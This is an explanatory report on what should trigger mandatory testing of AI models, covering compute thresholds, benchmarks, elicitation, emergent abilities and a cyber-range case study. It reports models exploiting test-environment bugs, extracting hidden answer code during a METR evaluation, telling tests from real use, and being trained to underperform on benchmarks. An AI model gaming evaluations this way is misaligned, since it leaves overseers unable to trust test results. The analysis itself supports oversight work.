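# When Must an AI Model Be Tested? Compute, Benchmark and Elicitation Triggers for Mandatory Testing

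## What starts a testing duty, and why the choice is hard

Some laws and company policies require the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as giving real help with a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks or escaping human control. Thorough tests take a lot of expert effort, so the requirement covers only some models. These are usually identified by a trigger, which is a measurable fact about a model or its developer that starts the duty to test. The best-known trigger is the amount of computing used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act uses it, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

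### Testing, notifying, publishing and reporting

A testing duty requires a developer to examine what a model can do, or to let somebody else examine it. The same law often imposes other duties, such as notifying a government that the developer has trained or plans to train a large model, publishing a document that describes how it manages risk, and reporting incidents to the authorities. A developer could meet all of these other duties without running any tests.

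In practice, a duty to report test results can pressure companies to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, read the 2023 executive order as not mandating tests. Companies had to hand over the results of their red-teaming (attempts by experts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model), and a company with nothing to hand over would have looked irresponsible. The AI Act goes further and lists model evaluation as a separate obligation.

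Regulators can learn from incident reports, but not from tests, about harms that nobody thought to list in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) values incident reports for this reason, though regulators learn from them only after the harm has occurred. The report also raises the possibility of exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test enough before release and publish a summary.

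### Triggers and capability thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule. Someone compares a quantity with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision on this principle. For AI, the quantity might describe:

- the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of the model, such as the computing spent on training
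- the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws
- the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it

They advise against ordinary measures of company size. Developers with few staff can build very influential models, and a headcount rule would also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

Their comparison with lead limits shows how AI differs from older fields. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and lead itself poisons children. Training compute does no harm itself and matters only because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous.

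A capability threshold is the level of ability that people worry about. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has one for cyberattacks that it calls "Critical". In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this earlier and ran further evaluations before it decided. Because checking a capability threshold already takes serious testing, it cannot easily serve as the trigger for testing. It can still limit what a company does afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes of the EU's code of practice for AI developers that fixing risk levels in advance stops a company from loosening its standards just before a release decision.

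### Where in a model's life a trigger can fire

Training a model starts with pre-training, a long run on a large and varied body of data. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total for the run is the model's training compute. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the US order, would take 10,000 such chips about a year. Companies budget for runs like this beforehand, so a compute trigger can apply before training starts.

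Post-training comes next and covers all training after that first large run. It includes fine-tuning, where the model learns from a smaller and more specialised set of examples, and reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for good results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A trigger based only on the size of the first run misses these improvements. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for a checkpoint within this stage, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

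A testing duty that starts only at release comes too late for the risks of developing and testing a model internally, since staff often use a model before the public does. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI recounts that some employees given limited access to a model built for long tasks ran into new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access. A month later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that these internal risks grow as models become more capable.

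Safety checks traditionally happen at release, when there are new facts to consider, such as the number of users. Release also changes the run-time compute and scaffolding available to the model. Run-time compute is the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts, and a user who pays for more of it often gets better work. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability increasingly comes from this stage, while the EU and US compute thresholds attach no obligation to run-time compute.

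Finally, customers and downloaders fine-tune the model or build their own scaffolds for it. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler think repeating the measurements and tests for every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome. They suggest repeating the evaluations periodically, and whenever the changes amount to a new family of models.

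A rule can use several of these moments as triggers. Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) agree to run light evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They may define those points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, run-time compute or "affordances", roughly what the model has the means to do. They must also carry out a full risk assessment, at least before the model goes on the market.

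### Compute, benchmarks and elicitation

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ranks the main ways of estimating capability by fidelity and cost. Training compute is the crudest and cheapest, benchmark scores fall in between, and dangerous-capability evaluations have the highest fidelity and cost the most.

Compute triggers are based on how much computation is used to train a model. They rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. A developer can calculate the amount of compute from the model's design and the amount of training data. The companies that rent out the chips can check this figure without seeing trade secrets.

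A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark (MMLU), for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Under a benchmark trigger, a model that scores above a set threshold must be tested further. The score measures the model's own performance, so it is more closely related to the danger than compute is, but the benchmark can't be run until the model exists. Scores also mislead when the test questions have leaked into the training data, and they stop distinguishing between the best models once those all score near the top.

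Elicitation is testers' deliberate effort to find the most a model can do. They rewrite prompts, add tools and scaffolds, allow more run-time compute or fine-tune the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. It also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that on some tasks the choice of elicitation made far more difference than the model version. The EU code requires elicitation that matches what a potential misuser could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). An elicitation trigger starts or tightens the testing duty when testers using these methods find a worrying ability.

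### The circularity

A testing duty should fall on models with dangerous abilities, but only testing reveals which models those are. If a law applied to "models with dangerous abilities", developers would have to test every model to learn which ones the law required them to test. So the duty has to depend on a fact that people can establish before full testing. Any such fact is a proxy for danger and will sometimes select the wrong models.

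A legislature could avoid relying on a proxy by requiring full tests of every model, but this would burden every university group and small company and flood the regulator with results to check. Staged testing looks more promising. Developers would run a cheap test on many models and an expensive one on those that do well. This reduces the error, but the cheap test is itself a proxy, and a capable model can do badly on it if testers elicit its abilities poorly. Forecasting abilities before training would also help if it worked. Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that such forecasts were probably still highly unreliable because forecasters disagreed so much.

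If anything, the argument overstates what testing can reveal. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected.

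How badly a proxy errs depends on how many steps separate it from harm. Heim and Koessler count three for compute: training compute correlates with the model's prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk. None of these correlations is tight. Capability can jump, or seem to jump, while prediction error falls smoothly. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, so even a perfect measure of capability would not fully predict it.

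### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can miss a dangerous model, or it can raise a false alarm by requiring tests of a harmless one.

Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year, and three of them could give real help with a biological weapon. Two of the three are very large. The third took only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, but its developer then fine-tuned it intensively on laboratory methods. The law requires testing above a training compute threshold, and the legislature is considering where to set it.

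| Line (FLOP) | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 14 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 10²⁶ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold on this scale picks out exactly the three dangerous models. Any threshold low enough to include the fine-tuned one also includes larger, harmless models. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better proxy or a second one alongside the first.

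A miss is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to an unneeded round of tests, while a miss could let a weapon-capable model be released untested. This favours a low threshold, but only up to a point, because false alarms take up the time of skilled testers and regulators and burden small developers most. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's *Safety & Security Chapter* had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be in scope, and they warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

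The requirements placed on models above a threshold matter as much as where the threshold is set. Heim and Koessler would attach light, provisional requirements to crude proxies and save burdensome, definitive ones for better proxies. A false alarm does little damage if it only leads to a letter to the regulator, but a great deal if it blocks a release.

### Five criteria for a trigger

Heim and Koessler list features that a good metric should have, as do Bommasani and colleagues. Their overlapping lists together yield five criteria.

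- It tracks risk. Models above the line should be more dangerous, on the whole, than models below it. The other four criteria are worth little if this one fails.
- It is available early. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can count users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company can hardly follow rules about training data if it learns after deployment that the rules applied.
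- It is cheap to measure. That takes agreement on method as well as a modest bill. Researchers have several competing benchmarks for mathematical ability alone, and a law that relied on "mathematical ability" would invite a dispute over which one to use.
- It is hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known benchmark while it keeps the underlying skill, whereas cutting compute usually costs real ability. Outside checks matter here as well. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, with the result that hardly any complied. Compute rules have a similar weakness for now: they rest on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).
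- It can be updated. Regulators need the power to change the number, and also to replace the metric when it stops working. The right direction is not always obvious. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which argues for lowering a compute line. Evidence that the models above it are harmless argues for raising it.

These criteria conflict. Compute can be measured early and cheaply and is fairly hard to fake, but it is a weak indicator of whether a particular model can help build a weapon. Dangerous-capability evaluations test this directly, but they come late, cost more and are easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler expect a similar trade-off for most metrics, because quantities that are easier to measure tend to be less closely connected to risk.

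## Emergent capabilities: which jumps can be predicted

A trigger is easiest to set when models improve steadily. If each new model is only a little better than the last, a legislature can set the trigger some way below the dangerous level and expect warning before a model reaches that level. Emergent capabilities would remove that margin. These are abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody predicted from the smaller models' results.

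### Sudden, unpredicted and unpredictable

People who call an ability emergent may mean that it appeared suddenly, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody could have predicted it. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. An ability can also grow slowly and still surprise everyone because nobody measured it. The claim that nobody could have predicted a jump is much harder to establish than the other two, because it requires ruling out every possible forecasting method.

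If abilities appear suddenly, developers need to test at short intervals. If people merely failed to predict them, better forecasts could give regulators time to act. If abilities are truly unpredictable, regulators can't identify dangerous models from anything known before training, and the law has to rely on tests of the models themselves. Some apparent jumps are discoveries of latent capabilities, which a model already had but did not show under ordinary prompting.

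### The 2022 survey

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not. They collected published results for several families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted each model's score on a task against its training compute. They counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to a certain size and then rose well above chance.

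| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU, averaged over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

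These models are small by today's standards. Even the training compute in the last row is only a quarter of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the figures are of historical interest.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning task when given one example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3's developers had the relevant results but did not foresee that scaling up the same kind of model would be enough. This is good evidence that nobody predicted the jump, though someone might have been able to.

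Wei and colleagues conclude that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller models alone. They also note that the size at which an ability appears can vary. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, scored close to chance. Better training data may explain this. A law that set its threshold at the size where an ability first appeared could therefore miss a later, smaller model with the same ability.

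### The scoring objection

A test can make steady progress look sudden if it gives no credit for partly correct answers. Wei and colleagues had noticed this, and found that on six tasks the models' prediction error was already falling at sizes where their scores were still near chance. They considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps. They also could not predict from the falling error where a jump would come.

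Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put far more weight on scoring. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper assumes, for illustration, that the prediction error per token falls smoothly as a model gets larger:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−L(N)), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If an answer has n tokens and the test gives credit only when all are right, the expected score is about pⁿ.

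The same arithmetic applies to any long task in which every step has to succeed. For 30 steps, it gives:

| Chance of success per step | Chance of finishing the task | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.12% | about 2,400 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 70 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 13 |
| 0.97 | 40% | 6 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 3 |

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the success rate from about 4% to about 74%. A second problem is that testers who give the weakest of these models 20 attempts will almost certainly see 20 failures (right-hand column) and conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

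The formula treats the steps as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. It underestimates a model that notices and repairs its mistakes. A model that cannot do one particular step will always fail the task, however good it is at the other 29, and its average success rate per step will not show why.

They tested their explanation in three ways. They gave four models from the GPT-3 family two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Ability seemed to jump for the longer answers when they counted only fully correct answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model got the whole answer right more often than chance.

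Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces two indicators to the BIG-Bench project, "linearity" for steady improvement and "breakthroughness" for jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score for jumps. It divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a score of 4, while results of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 40 give 39.

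At most 5 of the 39 scoring rules used in BIG-Bench produced any jumps by this measure. One of the 2022 survey's authors had separately compiled a list of claimed emergent abilities by hand, and two all-or-nothing rules accounted for more than 92% of them. One gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option highest, and the other only if its answer matches the correct text exactly. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

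Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small image models whose errors fell smoothly as the models got larger, then counted an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they do not claim that language models can't have such abilities. They could not run their own tests on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the models behind the original claims, because the developers kept the models private.

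Later work suggests that scoring explains many jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. On both measures, as with ordinary accuracy, models improved only once their prediction error in pre-training had dropped below a certain threshold. Developers track that error closely, so such a threshold would make a useful warning sign. But it has to be found separately for each ability, and that takes a model that has already passed it.

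*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These measures are very different from dangerous capabilities, and the models were small. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes some reported jumps to the choice of metric, but also cites studies that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. Researchers still cannot tell in general which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model.

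### Who tracks the smooth measure?

For a regulator, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one, because an intruder who completes only 29 of the 30 steps needed to steal a file has failed to steal it. If a new model raises the success rate for the whole task from 4% to 74%, the danger has jumped, regardless of how much the probability of completing each step changed. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding helps only if somebody chooses the task in advance, measures partial success on a series of models and acts on the trend.

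This is harder for dangerous tasks than for arithmetic. Testers can check a sum digit by digit, but an attack on a computer network can take many routes, so they have to decide what counts as progress. One way is to divide the attack into stages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate in this way. Ten attempts is too few to estimate either completion rate precisely, but the example shows how small an improvement testers would need to detect.

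Models can also make test results unreliable by cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its standard set of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and used methods the tasks did not allow. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The trend in METR's results therefore has no clear data point for this model.

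### Attempts at prediction

Signatories of the EU's code of practice have to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. Heim and Koessler judged such forecasts unreliable in 2024, and researchers have since tried several ways of making them.

One approach is to fit curves across many existing models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with about 100 public models from different developers. The researchers reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying dimensions of ability and related performance on harder tasks to those dimensions. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that they could predict from weaker models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) from its scores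 on simpler tests. This method needs at least some models that have begun to improve on the task, because if every model scores zero, the data don't show where the curve will start to rise.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used small models that perform no better than chance on a task to predict when larger models would succeed at it. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump in performance happen in weaker models. So they fine-tuned small models with different amounts of data, recorded when performance rose above chance, and extrapolated to the point where larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. They tested this on four benchmarks where the jump had already happened, including MMLU, and in some cases correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

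Forecasting abilities at up to four times the compute is useful to a developer planning its next model, but it does not extend from the AI Act's threshold to the one in the revoked US order, which was ten times higher. The method is also awkward for dangerous abilities, since it would involve training small models to carry out cyberattacks or help with weapons.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how often a model will misbehave once many people use it. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests. A test with 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of catching this, but a billion requests from the public would produce about 1,000 cases. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request in a small sample. The highest probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of requests, which let the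 researchers forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This could help decide whether a finished model needs more testing before a wide release, but it does not forecast what the next model will be able to do.

Other results from 2025 are mixed. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 past models. They then predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. The best published scores then were a little above 80%. The forecast was fairly good, but it was for an average over hundreds of tasks, many of which models were already solving. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks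 scaled predictably only 39% of the time. Small changes in the experimental setup could make a predictable trend unpredictable.

These studies suggest that forecasts work best over short distances, for averages over many tasks, and when current models already have some success. None of these conditions holds when a regulator is worried about a specific attack that no model has yet carried out.

### A recent case: Zero Energy

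In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a jump of this kind. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for safely measuring hacking ability. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help.

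| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

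Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists most of them:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion.
- A setup error in a router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
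- AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no real users. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

The setup error matters most for the claim that the models can defeat a hardened network, because the network was less hardened than AISI intended. It matters less for the comparison between models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same error. The results may also understate what the models can do. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

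The results alone don't prove that anything changed abruptly inside the models, although the jump looks as sudden as any in the 2022 survey. They are all-or-nothing scores from a small number of runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%. On a task with 30 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from about 95% to 99% would be enough to raise the overall rate from about 22% to 78%.

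However, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This suggests that they had gained a new kind of skill, although a model that is slightly more reliable at every step also gets further and has more chances to show such behaviour.

The people best placed to predict the result failed to do so. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", and the UK's AI minister said that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027. Their expectations were probably off by months rather than years. The institute also had reason to expect rapid progress, since models had first completed The Last Ones in April and had then come to complete it more often than not.

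A test with many tasks of graded difficulty gave a clearer signal. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy would have shown only failure followed by complete success. Preliminary tests also led OpenAI to suspect, before release, that Astra might be "Critical", one level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol.

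Both warnings came from testing Astra itself, in time to affect its release but too late to inform the decision to train it. For an earlier warning, somebody would have had to run a graded test on a series of older models and on unfinished versions of Astra, and to know in advance what score corresponds to being able to break into a hardened network. Nobody had the data to work out that score before the first model broke into one.

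## Training compute as a trigger

Developers can estimate training compute before they start training a model. It therefore gives an earlier signal than even a well-graded hacking test, which can't be run until the model exists.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula leaves out some smaller operations but comes very close to the actual total. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Wei and colleagues list.

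Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, therefore uses the number of parameters active for each token as N.

Two models from 2024 show the difference this makes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

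| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |

The smaller figure for DeepSeek-V3 already covers the training of every expert, since each token trains the experts that process it. Counting all 671 billion parameters for every token would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model above the lower threshold, but that total would include operations that never took place.

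DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the training compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, it still did better on most benchmarks, and much better on multilingual, coding and maths tests. DeepSeek compared the two models before fine-tuning, so later training does not explain the gap. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, despite DeepSeek-V3's higher scores. However, none of these tests measured dangerous abilities.

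### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler know that relying on compute leads to such mistakes, but they argue, for several reasons, that it is still the most suitable metric for deciding which models to examine more closely.

The most important reason to use training compute as a trigger is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Later work supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Scores on this scale rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute produced a roughly equal improvement. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier came mainly from compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic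 improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

This suggests that a new dangerous ability will probably appear first in one of the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same argument, noting that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. DeepSeek-V3 fits this pattern because it caught up with abilities that other leading models already had. Training compute is a much weaker guide to where an ability will appear after that.

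Compute is also known early. Heim and Koessler point out that this lets the developer protect the model from theft during training. A rule that applied only after testing would come too late for that.

Outsiders can check the figure, too. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for each trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million for the full 14.8 trillion. To perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is normal for a large run. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the compute, the chips would have been running at an implausible 3% of top speed. A cloud company could spot such underreporting from the hours it billed, but the check is harder when developers own their chips.

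The premise that a compute threshold is hard to evade is more doubtful. Cutting compute weakens a model only if the training method stays the same, and developers can change the method. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* warns that a threshold gives developers another reason to look for ways to train with less compute.

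Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are natural progress that developers would pursue anyway. They may be right about developers' motives, but a dangerous model below the compute threshold goes untested whatever its developer intended.

Finally, training costs more as compute rises, so the duty to test falls mainly on companies that can afford testing. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for the final training run would cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. But the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, the $7 million run would cost about $3 million two years later.

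Heim and Koessler defend training compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A few precautions, such as tighter security, could apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests show little risk. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. Having that many users is a reason to check a platform for harm, not proof that it is harmful.

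### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models and so has a stake in such rules.

Much of the evidence consists of small models outperforming large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

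These comparisons are of parameter counts, though, and a small model can take a lot of compute to train. By *UberWeb*'s figures, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters. So some of the progress in small models may come from developers training them for longer, which a compute threshold would detect. DeepSeek-V3 supports Hooker's case better, because it used less compute as well as fewer active parameters.

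Compute predicts risk even less well than it predicts ability. Hooker imagines two models trained with equal compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, compares this to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. This would be a strong objection to a law that chose safeguards by compute alone, but it is weaker against one that uses compute only to decide which models to test, because the tests can reveal the difference between the two models.

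Hooker also finds gaps in how laws define the compute count. For mixtures of experts, it is reasonable to count the operations actually performed. It is harder to decide what to count when a product combines several separately trained models, or when a developer continues training a model that somebody else released. Multilingual models need more compute for each added language, so a single threshold could penalise a developer for serving more people.

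Developers can avoid separate thresholds for different kinds of model, and these thresholds may not track risk. The US executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the training data. xTrimoPGLM, a biological model, exceeded the threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute is a suitable measure for biological models. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data.

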